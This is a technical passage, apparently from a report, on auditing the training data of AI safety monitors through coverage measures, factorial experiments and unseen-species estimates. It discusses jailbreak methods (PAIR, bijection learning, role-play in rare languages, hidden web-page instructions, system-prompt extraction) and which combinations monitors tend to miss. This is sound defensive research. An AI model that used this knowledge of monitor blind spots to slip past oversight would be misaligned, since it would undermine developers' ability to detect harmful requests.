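The correlation also depended on the autoencoder's region factor. In initial experiments without it, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. Rotating a digit barely changes its brightness or whether it has a loop, so the other factors could not detect the rotation. The researchers knew that the test images would be rotated and added a factor that would detect it. Developers of a monitor don't know what attackers will change, so their list may not include a factor that detects it.

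Cody and colleagues also compared a training set of 9,000 images rotated by 15 degrees with one of 12,000 images split equally between 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They trained a network on each set and tested both networks on 30,000 images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The set difference coverage was almost the same (7.8% and 7.0%), but the number of test images with a missing pair fell from 1,337 with the first set to 232 with the second. Overall accuracy rose from about 73% to about 85%. The second set was also larger and included one of the test angles, so better coverage of pairs may have had little to do with the gain. Most of the gain came from images with no missing pairs, on which accuracy rose from 75% to 85%.

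### Filling the gaps

Generating examples of the pairs an audit finds missing, and training a monitor on them, may not improve it. In a similar experiment, Cody and colleagues trained the upright-digit network further on rotated images. Accuracy did not improve when they used only images with missing pairs, and mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Results improved when they instead added images from any autoencoder region that contained a missing pair. They suggest that isolated, unusual examples distort the boundary the network learns, and that examples from the surrounding region prevent this.

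For a monitor, this suggests generating varied attacks around each gap. If the training set lacks encoded English in uploaded files, the developers could add that combination, along with encoded attacks through other channels and attacks in uploaded files that use other renderings.

Experiments on detecting aircraft in satellite images of northern and southern California had more encouraging results. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* reports that a model trained on the 21,151 southern images lost accuracy on the 10,849 northern ones, while a model trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy on the southern ones. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a talk also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the likely reason: the southern images lacked 12% of the combinations in the northern ones, while the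 northern images lacked only 2% of those in the southern ones. Here the share of test combinations missing from training did predict which model would transfer badly, though two datasets are not much evidence.

The same talk describes retraining a model with a few images from the new region. Unlike in the digit experiment, choosing images that contained missing combinations gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses this idea to choose which unlabelled examples people should label first. In another of the talk's experiments, gaps involving the biome, the hour of day or the image resolution clearly affected aircraft detection, while gaps involving the satellite's viewing angle did not. Developers with a long list of gaps should therefore start with factors that have affected their monitor's miss rate before.

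### Learning the factors from data

If simple factors miss what matters, a program might find better ones. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, looked for them with *metric learning*, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes move further apart. They used six public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. After applying one of three metric-learning methods, they divided each dimension of the transformed data into five bins and treated it as a factor.

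They then trained three kinds of classifier and measured how much set difference coverage differed between correctly and incorrectly classified test examples. A bigger difference should make coverage more useful for anticipating errors. Six datasets, each with combinations of two, three and four factors, gave 18 cases. The best metric-learning method beat the original factors in 10 cases, tied in 5 and did worse in 3, all on the rice data.

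These results probably overstate how well the learned factors work. In each case, Cody and Freeman compared the original factors with whichever of the three methods did best. They also learned the transformations from all the data, including the labels of the test examples, which developers wouldn't have for future attacks.

Group size also confounds the comparison. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from the correctly classified test examples and from the misclassified ones. If a classifier is 90% accurate, the correctly classified group is nine times as large, so it will usually contain more combinations even if coverage has nothing to do with errors. The difference between the groups did grow with accuracy, as it would if group size were the cause. Comparing groups of equal size would remove the problem.

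Learned factors are also hard to act on. A developer can ask a language model for a French role-play, but to request an attack in the third bin of dimension six, they would first have to read examples from that bin and work out what the examples have in common.

### How often each combination appears

Combinatorial coverage gives the same credit to a pair that appears once and a pair that appears 10,000 times, although a single example has little effect on a monitor. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore propose measuring *frequency coverage*, the share of examples that contain each combination:

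F(c) = (number of examples that contain c) / (number of examples)

Low frequencies are easy to misread, because a pair's expected frequency depends on how many values its factors have. If the attacks in the six-factor example were spread evenly, each pair of topic and form would appear in 1/30 of them (3.3%), and each pair of topic and channel in 1/18 (5.6%). Developers should compare each pair's actual frequency with its expected one.

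It isn't clear that developers should then even out the differences in frequency. In a pilot study on one public dataset, Lanus and colleagues trained several classical machine-learning models on data with uneven frequencies. The unevenness sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Standard methods for ranking the importance of features did not predict which imbalances would matter, so developers would have to retrain the monitor with different frequencies to find out.

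A value that is much more common in attacks than in harmless examples needs attention even when coverage looks complete. If 3,000 of a monitor's 100,000 training attacks are in encoded English, but only 50 of its 100,000 harmless examples are, then 98% of the encoded examples are harmful, and the monitor could learn to detect the encoding instead of the attack. Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe a similar failure in a classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because the training data lacked huskies in snow.

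To find such problems, developers can include the label in every combination they count, an option called "label-centric counting" in the documentation for vtnsi's package. In the six-factor example, each of the 278 pairs then needs both harmful and harmless examples, so there are 556 combinations to check.

### Distances and clusters

All these measures need a list of factors. Developers can also compare attacks without one by using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model produces so that similar texts usually get similar lists. For each independent attack, they measure the distance to the nearest training attack.

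Since there is no obvious distance at which an attack stops being covered, the developers can use the generated data to set a cutoff. They hold back some generated attacks, measure how far each is from its nearest neighbour in the rest of the training set, and set the cutoff at the distance that 95% of them fall within. If 40% of the independent attacks are beyond the cutoff, the training set probably lacks something those attacks contain.

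Clustering helps developers find kinds of attacks that the training set is missing. They group the training attacks and independent attacks together by similarity, then look for groups that contain only independent ones. Reading a few attacks from such a group may reveal a value, or a whole factor, that the list should have included.

Embeddings can also measure how varied a single set is. One such measure, *geometric diversity*, puts the embeddings in the rows of a matrix V and calculates a determinant:

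G = det(V Vᵀ)

For two examples with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second embedding is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the examples are more alike and G is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the two embeddings are identical, G is 0. In general, G is the square of the volume that the embeddings span.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) measured the geometric diversity of sets of test images, using four datasets and five neural networks. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. More diverse sets tended to reveal more faults. This is evidence for using geometric diversity to choose tests, but they did not test whether training on more diverse data produces a better classifier.

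The measure, G, is always 0 when a set has more examples than each embedding has numbers, so developers can't use it on 400,000 attacks at once. They would have to remove duplicates and then compare random samples of the same size.

Embeddings can miss differences that matter to a monitor. The embedding model may place two texts close together because they share a subject, even if only one contains a trick that defeats the monitor. It may also place texts far apart because of details the monitor ignores. An attack can only show up as distant from the training set if somebody has already collected it.

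### Safety directions inside a language model

The six criteria in *RACC*, published in February 2026, use only the parts of a model's activations that relate to harm. The method starts with a *calibration set* of 100 harmful prompts. It records the activations they produce in the middle layers of a language model and uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which these activations vary most. A new prompt x then gets a score for each direction:

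f_j(x) = v_jᵀ (h(x) − μ₀)

Here h(x) is the prompt's activations, μ₀ is the average for the calibration set and v_j is the jth direction. Some directions had recognisable meanings. The prompts that scored highest on one were about making weapons, and those on another were about self-harm.

Each criterion is the share of some set of targets that a group of prompts reaches.

| Criterion | A target counts as covered when |
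|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Some prompt scores above a threshold on the direction |
| Top-k feature coverage | The direction is one of the two strongest for some prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Some prompt's score falls in a given range, with ten ranges per direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Some prompt is closest to a given cluster, out of 32 found in the calibration set |
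| Pairwise concept coverage | One prompt scores above a threshold on both directions in a pair |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Some prompt is closest to a given cluster but far from its centre |

The tests of the criteria used three language models with about 7 billion parameters each and two public collections of harmful prompts. A useful measure should rise only slightly when someone adds harmless prompts or paraphrases to a test set. The table shows the average percentage rise after each kind of addition on the ORBench collection, for the six RACC criteria and for five older criteria based on individual neurons.

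| Prompts added | RACC criteria | Neuron criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 2.7 | 43.3 |
| Paraphrases of prompts already in the set | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| More harmful prompts from the same collection | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 17.9 | 12.9 |

The neuron criteria rose most for harmless prompts, which are useless for this kind of test. RACC scores also rose with variety, averaging 52% higher for 100 prompts from ten categories of harm than for 100 from two, while the neuron criteria were only 1% higher.

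The researchers tested a practical use by building a pool in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless, then ranking batches by how much coverage they added. On the SorryBench collection, 70% of the prompts in the first half of RACC's ranking were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria and about 50% expected from random selection.

RACC still depends on a list, because someone has to choose the harmful prompts in its calibration set. In one experiment, the researchers calibrated it on two categories of harm. A test set from two other categories scored 25% lower than a set of the same size from the calibrated ones. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it is a drawback for someone looking for unknown attacks, because an unfamiliar kind of attack may add little to the score. The calibration set also has to be large enough. With only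 10 prompts, RACC could hardly distinguish successful jailbreaks from paraphrases.

The pairwise criterion was also sensitive to individual prompts and to the threshold. On one model, the prompt that added the most pairs was a harmless-sounding question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It scored above the threshold on 24 of the 64 directions, so it covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs. On another model, the basic test set already covered every pair at the default threshold, so adding jailbreaks could not raise the score. The researchers offer a version that sets its thresholds from the calibration data.

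RACC measures the coverage of test prompts for language models, and nobody using it has shown that training a monitor on prompts with higher coverage lowers its miss rate. It may be most relevant to activation probes, which use the same kind of activations as RACC. RACC also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Does coverage predict errors?

Researchers have argued about this since they began adapting software test coverage to neural networks. The early measures counted parts of the network. *Neuron coverage*, for example, is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. It resembles the share of a program's lines that its tests run.

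Neuron coverage is easy to achieve and depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran a standard test set on one small digit classifier and measured neuron coverage of 100% with a threshold of 0 and 24% with a threshold of 0.75.

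Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made a more basic objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Earlier studies had reported that tests with high coverage found more errors, but those tests often included *adversarial examples*, inputs altered specifically to fool the network. Li and colleagues argued that the deliberate search for errors probably explained this result, and that high coverage contributed little. In their preliminary experiments with natural inputs, a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number of inputs the network misclassified.

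*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) also questions the assumption that inputs in the same group behave alike. It points out that adversarial examples are spread throughout the groups these criteria define, so testing one input reveals little about the others in its group.

Later experiments mostly supported the objection. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 sets of test images while deliberately increasing neuron coverage. The correlation between coverage and the success of adversarial attacks was strong and positive in only 2 of 64 experimental results, and negative in 33. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between existing coverage criteria and faults when they used natural images.

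The objection is strongest against simple neuron coverage, because more elaborate criteria have done better. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a measure based on how whole layers behave and reports that it correlates with a test set's ability to reveal faults. *NPC* (Xie, 2022) reports that coverage of a network's decision paths responds to both natural and adversarial errors. Yan (2020) found that structural measures and other kinds complement each other.

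Cody and colleagues used the rotated-digit results to reply to Li and colleagues. They argued that set difference coverage avoids the problem with adversarial examples because it compares two sets of real inputs instead of measuring against every possible combination. They also said that measuring the data directly is equivalent to measuring the network's input layer, and that their correlation therefore refuted the claim that coverage and error are unrelated.

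The reply shows that some measure of coverage can correlate with error. But its factors were the digit, its shape, its brightness and an autoencoder region, which are quite different from neuron activations in an input layer. Cody and colleagues did not repeat Li and colleagues' experiment, so the doubts about neuron coverage remain. Also, an image rotated by 90 degrees is not adversarial, because nobody chose it by watching which images the network got wrong.

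An attacker can keep rewording a French role-play attack until the monitor misses it, without changing the value of any factor the audit lists, so the audit would count the successful version as covered. Coverage may still help predict errors on attacks that people wrote without feedback from the monitor, and developers can check this for their own monitor.

Suppose the developers have 200 independent attacks, of which 60 contain a pair missing from the training data. If the monitor misses 18 of those 60 (30%) and 14 of the other 140 (10%), the 20-percentage-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a missing pair is a useful warning that this monitor may miss an attack. If the two miss rates are about the same, the developers should look for a factor that separates the missed attacks from the rest before putting more effort into filling gaps.

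## Designed experiments on the trained monitor

An audit can show that a monitor misses more of the attacks that contain a particular pair of values, but not that the pair causes the misses. For example, attackers who write in rare languages may also write longer prompts, and the length could cause the misses. In a *designed experiment*, developers choose the combinations of values, generate new attacks for each one, and record how many the monitor misses at the threshold the company uses. Because they decide which values occur together, they can separate the effect of language from the effect of length.

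### Full factorial designs

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the chosen values. The six-factor example has 5,400 combinations, so developers would probably start with two values per factor, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

| Factor | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| A: form of request | Plain question | Role-play |
| B: rendering | Standard English | Rarely written language |
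| C: conversation structure | One short message | Request inside a very long text |
| D: form of output | Explanation | Computer code |
| E: channel | Typed message | Uploaded file |
| F: topic | Fraud | Cyberattacks |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average miss rate when the factor takes its second value minus the average when it takes its first. Each average covers all 32 combinations of the other five factors. Two factors have an *interaction* if the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

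Developers should build the 64 versions from the same underlying requests where they can, so that an unusually easy request doesn't make one value look safe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *BrowseSafe++*. They converted web pages, some containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, into several formats and checked that the hidden instructions were still there. Their text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML but 7.40% of the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format. Developers should also run harmless near-neighbours through the design, because otherwise a value that makes the monitor flag everything would look like one it handles well.

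### An interaction that single-factor tests miss

Suppose a monitor has these miss rates, with the other four factors at their first values:

| | Plain question | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 2% | 4% |
| Rarely written language | 4% | 40% |

A developer who tests one factor at a time starts with a plain question in English, then changes only the form to a role-play, then only the language to a rare one. The monitor misses 2% of the plain English questions, and each change adds 2 percentage points, so adding the effects predicts a miss rate of 6% for a role-play in a rare language. The real rate is 40%. More attempts at the same three tests wouldn't reveal this, because none of them contains both changes. With six factors, this method tests seven combinations, none of which changes two factors together.

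The factorial design includes the fourth cell, but reporting only the main effects would still be misleading. In this table, the average miss rate is 22% for role-plays and 3% for plain questions, a difference of 19 points. However, role-play adds only 2 points in English and 36 in a rare language. Developers should therefore report the miss rate in each cell when two factors interact.

With more factors, it is easier to find interactions with a *logistic regression*, which models the odds of a miss:

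log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂

Here p is the probability of a miss, x₁ is 1 for a role-play and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 for a rare language and 0 otherwise. The last term is the interaction, which is nonzero only when both changes are present. The table gives β₀ = −3.89, β₁ = β₂ = 0.71 and β₃ = 2.06. The first three coefficients alone predict a miss rate of 7.8% for the combination. The interaction multiplies the predicted odds of a miss by e^2.06, or about 7.8.

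With 200 attempts in each cell, the expected counts are 4, 8, 8 and 80 misses, and the 95% interval for β₃ runs from about 0.6 to 3.5. With only 50 attempts per cell, the interval would include 0 because β₃ depends on ratios between very small numbers of misses. The jump from 4% to 40% would still be clear from the counts.

If the same request appears in several attacks, the regression should also allow for some requests being harder to detect than others. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a factorial test of whether language models detect text that someone else has inserted into their answers. Its regression includes an interaction term like β₃ and a random intercept, which is a separate adjustment for each test item. As a check, the paper also reports the regression without random intercepts, using standard errors that allow for correlation between results on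 the same item.

Developers can find an interaction in one measure but not in another. In the earlier example, three disguises each lowered a monitor's score by 1.5. They had no interaction in the scores but would appear to have a three-way interaction in the miss rate.

### Fractional designs and the effects they confuse

A *fractional factorial design* tests a chosen subset of the 64 combinations. Developers can code each factor's first value as −1 and its second as +1, then keep the 32 combinations whose six codes multiply to +1. In these attacks, zero, two, four or six factors take their second value.

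The saving makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call *aliasing*. In these 32 runs, A × B always equals C × D × E × F, so any estimate of the interaction between A and B also includes the interaction among the other four factors. Developers have to assume that the four-factor interaction is small.

NIST's *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution* defines a design's *resolution* as the length of the shortest product of factors that is constant throughout the design. Here the only constant product is ABCDEF, so the resolution is six, written VI. To run a quarter of the combinations, developers can use all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D and set E = ABC and F = BCD in each run. The constant products are then ABCE, BCDF and ADEF, so the resolution is IV.

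| Runs | Resolution | Main effects confused with | Two-factor interactions confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Full design | Nothing | Nothing |
| 32 | VI | Five-factor interactions | Four-factor interactions |
| 16 | IV | Three-factor and five-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions, and four-factor ones |

In the 32-run design, the 20 three-factor interactions also form ten pairs, and the two effects in each pair can't be separated. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* describes an experiment that used this design to test six on-off changes to an audit report. The researchers assumed that interactions among four or more factors were negligible.

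With 16 runs, the design cannot distinguish the A × B interaction from C × E. If the monitor often misses role-plays in rare languages, the results will look the same as if it often missed very long texts in uploaded files. Every two-factor interaction in this design is confounded with at least one other. The simplest remedy is to test the two suspected combinations separately, with the other factors at their first values. NIST also describes *folding over*, in which the experimenter repeats the runs with one factor's values swapped. This separates all the two-factor interactions that involve the swapped factor. Repeating half the runs can be enough for a resolution IV design, so this would take eight more.

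A covering array guarantees only that each combination appears at least once. These fractions also make the combinations appear equally often, so developers can estimate effects. In the 16-run design, every combination of values for any three factors appears exactly twice.

Fractional designs save the most work when each combination needs its own template or a person to write it. If a model can generate any combination on request, the full 64 may take little more work than 16, because the developers can spread the same total number of attempts across them. But with ten factors, a full design has 1,024 combinations. For that case, NIST lists a 128-run design of resolution V, which keeps main effects and two-factor interactions separate from one another.

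### How many attempts an experiment needs

To compare two miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts needed in each group, or arm, is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 attempts per arm and 2,280 in total.

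Six separate experiments of 2,280 attempts each would take 13,680 attempts. A balanced factorial design can test all six factors with the same 2,280 attempts, because half of them have each factor's first value and half have its second. That is about 36 attempts per combination if the design uses all 64 combinations of values, or 143 if it uses only 16. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* gives a similar calculation for a trial of seven components of a treatment for depression. Detecting a small effect of a component required 632 participants, so seven separate experiments would have needed 4,424.

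The figure of 2,280 is a minimum. If the other factors make attacks harder to detect, the averages might be 10% and 12% instead of 2% and 4%, and detecting the same 2-point difference would take about 3,840 attempts per arm. Detecting a 2-point interaction, where one factor's effect is 2 points larger when a second factor changes, takes about four times as many attempts as detecting a 2-point main effect.

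Rewording the same request doesn't give independent attempts either. Suppose each request appears in ten versions, all in the same arm, and the results for any two versions of a request have a correlation of 0.2. Then 1,140 attempts are worth only about 407 independent ones, since 1,140 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 407. Using each request equally often in both arms avoids much of this loss, but the developers still need many different requests to know whether the result generalizes.

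### Using the results to choose new data

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) used designed experiments to decide which images to add to a vision model's training data. In one experiment, Sarkar planted two faults in the 30,000 training images for a shape-recognition model. Each shape always appeared in its own range of horizontal positions, and the images covered only a few orientations. Sarkar then measured how much the model's error varied with each factor. The results identified both faults, and adding images aimed at them raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%.

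However, adding the same number of images chosen at random from the full range of factors raised accuracy to 82.4%. Sarkar treats this as a reference point because it draws on a balanced set of images that developers may not have. Developers who generate attacks from a list can sample the list evenly, so the diagnosis may be more useful for explaining a failure than for choosing data. The analysis also covers only main effects. In the example above, it would show that role-plays and rare languages both matter, but not that most misses come from attacks that combine them.

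Fixing one weakness can also create another. In a second experiment, Sarkar retrained a model with a penalty for relying on features such as background complexity. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly a factor affects the error, fell from 89.8 to 9.8 for background complexity but rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle. After retraining, developers should therefore repeat the whole experiment, including the factors that had little effect before.

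### Retraining without part of the data

The experiments so far test values that the developers have listed and probably included in the training data. The developers can estimate how the monitor would handle something they left out by removing some attacks from that data, retraining the monitor and measuring its miss rate on the removed attacks.

| Removed from training | Example | What the miss rate then measures |
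|---|---|---|
| One value | All role-plays | Detection of a new value of a known factor |
| One pair | Role-plays in rarely written languages, keeping other role-plays and other attacks in those languages | Detection of a new combination of familiar values |
| A whole factor | Every attack that isn't a typed message, so that the channel never varies | Detection of attacks that vary in a way nobody listed |

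New combinations of familiar values are a realistic concern. Most page pairs in BrowseSafe++ contain hidden instructions found on real websites. In 24.4% of all the pairs, the instruction shared no language with the page around it. A developer who had collected attacks in many languages, but each in the same language as its page, would have missed this pattern.

The miss rate could rise after removal simply because the monitor had less training data. As a control, the developers should also retrain after removing the same number of attacks at random, and they should repeat both versions because training results vary by chance. The tags also need to be accurate, since any role-plays left in the data would make the monitor look better at detecting unfamiliar attacks than it is. When Checkervarty measured transfer by removing one kind of conversation at a time, a person read 180 samples and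 agreed with the tagging model on all of them.

The developers also have to decide whether to remove the matching harmless examples. If they remove every harmful role-play but keep the harmless ones, the monitor may learn that role-plays are safe, and the measured miss rate will probably be higher than it would be for a technique that is new to everyone. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test that avoids this by also holding out harmless sessions from the same computers as the removed attacks. The researchers left out one of seven attack families at a time and compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, in which every type of attack appears in both training and test data. They treat the cross-validation result as a ceiling and the result on the missing families as the one relevant to deployment.

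A good result may show only that the removed attacks resemble the remaining ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract the hidden instructions that developers give a chatbot. The researchers removed each of four attack families in turn from the training data, and the detector still caught an average of 99.98% of the removed family with no false alarms. But all four families had the same goal, so training on the other three may have taught the detector most of what it needed to catch the fourth. The result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch attacks with a different goal.

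The same problem arises when all the data come from one generation process. Alfano and colleagues trained probes under one condition of their automated red-teaming campaign and tested them under another. In five of six cases, this changed the partial AUROC (AUROC computed only over low false-alarm rates) by at most 0.012. But all three of their probes were better at detecting harm in new conversations from real deployment and vendor sources when trained on a mixture that included data from those sources than when trained on the campaign alone. The mixed set was slightly smaller, so the gain did not come from having more data. Developers should therefore hold out whole sources as well as values.

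The worked example has 26 values and 278 pairs, so removing each in turn would mean retraining the monitor more than 300 times. This may be practical for a probe. For a fine-tuned classifier, developers could start with the six whole factors and the few values that matter most.

### Counting successes across configurations

Researchers often report an automated attack's success rate for only one or a few of its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this leaves out. They used PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request to get another model to answer it. The attacking model followed one of three templates (role-play, logical appeal or endorsement by an authority) for one, two or three rounds. They ran all nine configurations on the same 100 requests. The table shows the percentage of requests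 that succeeded.

| Target model | Best configuration | Average of nine | At least one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69 | 39.7 | 88 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75 | 51.6 | 93 |

The last column is the *union* of the successes. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration failed on 19 requests that another one got through. The union is a better measure of exposure than the best configuration's rate, because an attacker whose request fails with one template can try the next. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the best rate, the average and the union together. They also measure how unrepresentative the best rate is by dividing the gap between the best and average rates by the best rate. For Mistral-7B this is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425.

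Part of the increase from best to union may come from making more attempts rather than from varying them. If the three templates had succeeded independently at their three-round rates of 53%, 55% and 69%, their union would have been 93%, so a union of 88% doesn't show that the templates suit different requests. Running the best configuration three times would have been a useful comparison.

Results for a second attack, bijection learning, suggest that repetition matters. This attack teaches the target model a made-up code and then asks the harmful question in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 configurations succeeded on 81% of requests, and at least one configuration succeeded on every request. But the best configuration left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was effectively in plain text. Six configurations left the letters unchanged and differed only in how many teaching examples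 they gave. On 95% of requests, at least one of these six succeeded.

These experiments measured harmful answers from small models without a monitor. With a monitor, developers can count a request as exposed if at least one configuration draws a harmful answer without triggering the monitor. They need to use the same requests in every configuration and record each result, because they can't calculate the union of exposed requests from success rates alone. A factorial experiment using shared requests already produces these records.

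### When other designs work better

A design that tests only two values of each factor can miss failures at the values in between. Suppose a monitor catches attacks hidden in 100 words and in 100,000 words but misses many in 5,000. Testing only the two extremes would suggest that length has no effect. NIST explains that adding tests with every factor at its midpoint can reveal that some factor has a curved effect, but can't show which one. Testing every combination of six factors with three values each would take 729 combinations.

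Some of the failures that Wan and Wang missed by testing only the strongest changes occurred just below maximum strength. For Qwen2.5-VL, lowering only the text change from strength 4 to strength 3 exposed more than half of the vulnerable questions those tests had missed.

A *space-filling design* is often better for factors that vary continuously, such as length or the position of the request in a document. A common type, the Latin hypercube, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are tests and uses each slice once. Twenty attacks then cover twenty different lengths and twenty positions. This shows curved relationships more clearly, but it suits factors such as topic less well because their values have no natural order.

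Developers who want to find failures quickly can use a *sequential design*, in which earlier results determine what to test next. Chen and colleagues built an automated attacker that groups its attempts by strategy and by the part of the goal still unmet. It favours groups that have come closest to success, with a bonus for groups it has tried less often, and rewrites the hidden instruction after each failure. This process raised the success rate of some instructions from a few percent of tasks to as much as 95.41%.

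Results from other models can guide the search too, and they help most when there are few tests. With ten tests per question, Wan and Wang found about 70% of the vulnerable questions this way, compared with about 30% when they started with the strongest changes. With 200 tests, the order made little difference.

A sequential search is a poor way to estimate a miss rate, because it concentrates on the attacks the monitor handles worst. If 60 of 200 attacks from the search get past the monitor, the miss rate across all the listed attacks could be far below 30%. Developers who need that rate should estimate it from a separate random or balanced sample.

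## Estimating the attacks nobody has listed

Audits and designed experiments can test only the attacks that developers have thought of or collected. To estimate what is missing, developers can borrow the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. Each recorded attack is like an animal in the survey, and each technique is like a species. If many techniques appear only once in the records, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

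Suppose a company has records of 500 attacks on its monitor, sorted by technique. Fifteen techniques appear once, nine appear twice, and the rest appear more often.

### The chance that the next attack is new

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next attack uses a technique absent from the records. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed that it is approximately

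M ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once and n is the number of records. Here M is 15/500, or 3%. Good credited the formula to Alan Turing. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace it to the two men's wartime work on German ciphers, when they needed to estimate how common rare code elements were, including elements they had not yet seen.

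If one record is picked at random from the 500, its technique will be absent from the other 499 only if it appeared once in the full set. That is true of 15 records, so the picked record has a 3% chance of having a new technique. The formula works because the 501st attack is in almost the same position as the picked record.

The algebra gives the same result. If a technique makes up a share p of all attacks, the probability that none of n records will contain it is (1 − p)^n. The expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all techniques, and the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is nearly identical. This holds for any number of techniques, however common each one is, as long as the records are independent draws from a stable mix of attacks.

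The estimate is rough because it depends on only 15 techniques. The usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a stricter guarantee that holds for any mix: with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80 / n). For 500 records, that limit is 23 percentage points, so under this guarantee the missing mass could be as high as 26%. Reducing the limit to 3 points would take about 29,000 records.

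Developers may also want to know about techniques that are in the records but too rare for a monitor to learn. Good's method estimates the combined share of techniques seen exactly r times as (r + 1) × f_(r+1) / n. For techniques seen once, this is 2 × 9 / 500 = 3.6%. Adding the missing mass gives an estimate that about 6.6% of future attacks will use a technique with at most one recorded example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) similarly extends the estimate for machine-learning systems by setting a minimum number of examples that a system needs of each kind of situation.

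### How many techniques are missing

A missing mass of 3% could consist of a few fairly common techniques or thousands of very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound for the number of unseen kinds in 1984:

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₀ is the number of unseen techniques and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For the company's records, the estimate is 15² / (2 × 9) = 12.5, so at least 12 or 13 techniques are probably missing.

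Chao and Colwell show how this follows from Good's results. The 15 techniques seen once make up about 3.6% of attacks, or an average of 0.24% each. Techniques that haven't appeared are probably no more common than that on average. If the unseen techniques make up 3% of attacks and average at most 0.24%, there must be at least 3 / 0.24 = 12.5 of them.

The bound is close to the true number if the unseen techniques are about as common as those seen once. If they are rarer, the true number is higher. Chao and Colwell's formula for a 95% interval gives between 4 and 42 unseen techniques in this example. Another of their formulas estimates that the company would need about 2,100 more attacks, over four times as many as it has, to find the minimum number of techniques.

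These methods can't provide an upper bound on the number of unseen techniques. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* explains that there could be many kinds too rare for any finite sample to detect. For example, 3,000 techniques that each made up 0.001% of attacks would together account for 3%. A sample of 500 attacks would contain about 15 of them, nearly all appearing only once, and Chao's formula could still give an estimate of only 12.5 unseen techniques.

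Efron and Thisted (1976) had the same problem when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. Chao's formula gives at least 23,800 more words, and Efron and Thisted's method gave at least 35,000. They wrote that "No upper bound is possible".

### Comparing what two teams found

Biologists also estimate animal populations by *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many in a second catch are marked. A company can use the same method with two red teams that work separately.

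Suppose one team finds 30 techniques and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all techniques, there are 24 / 0.40 = 60 in total. The teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 between them, so about 18 are still unknown.

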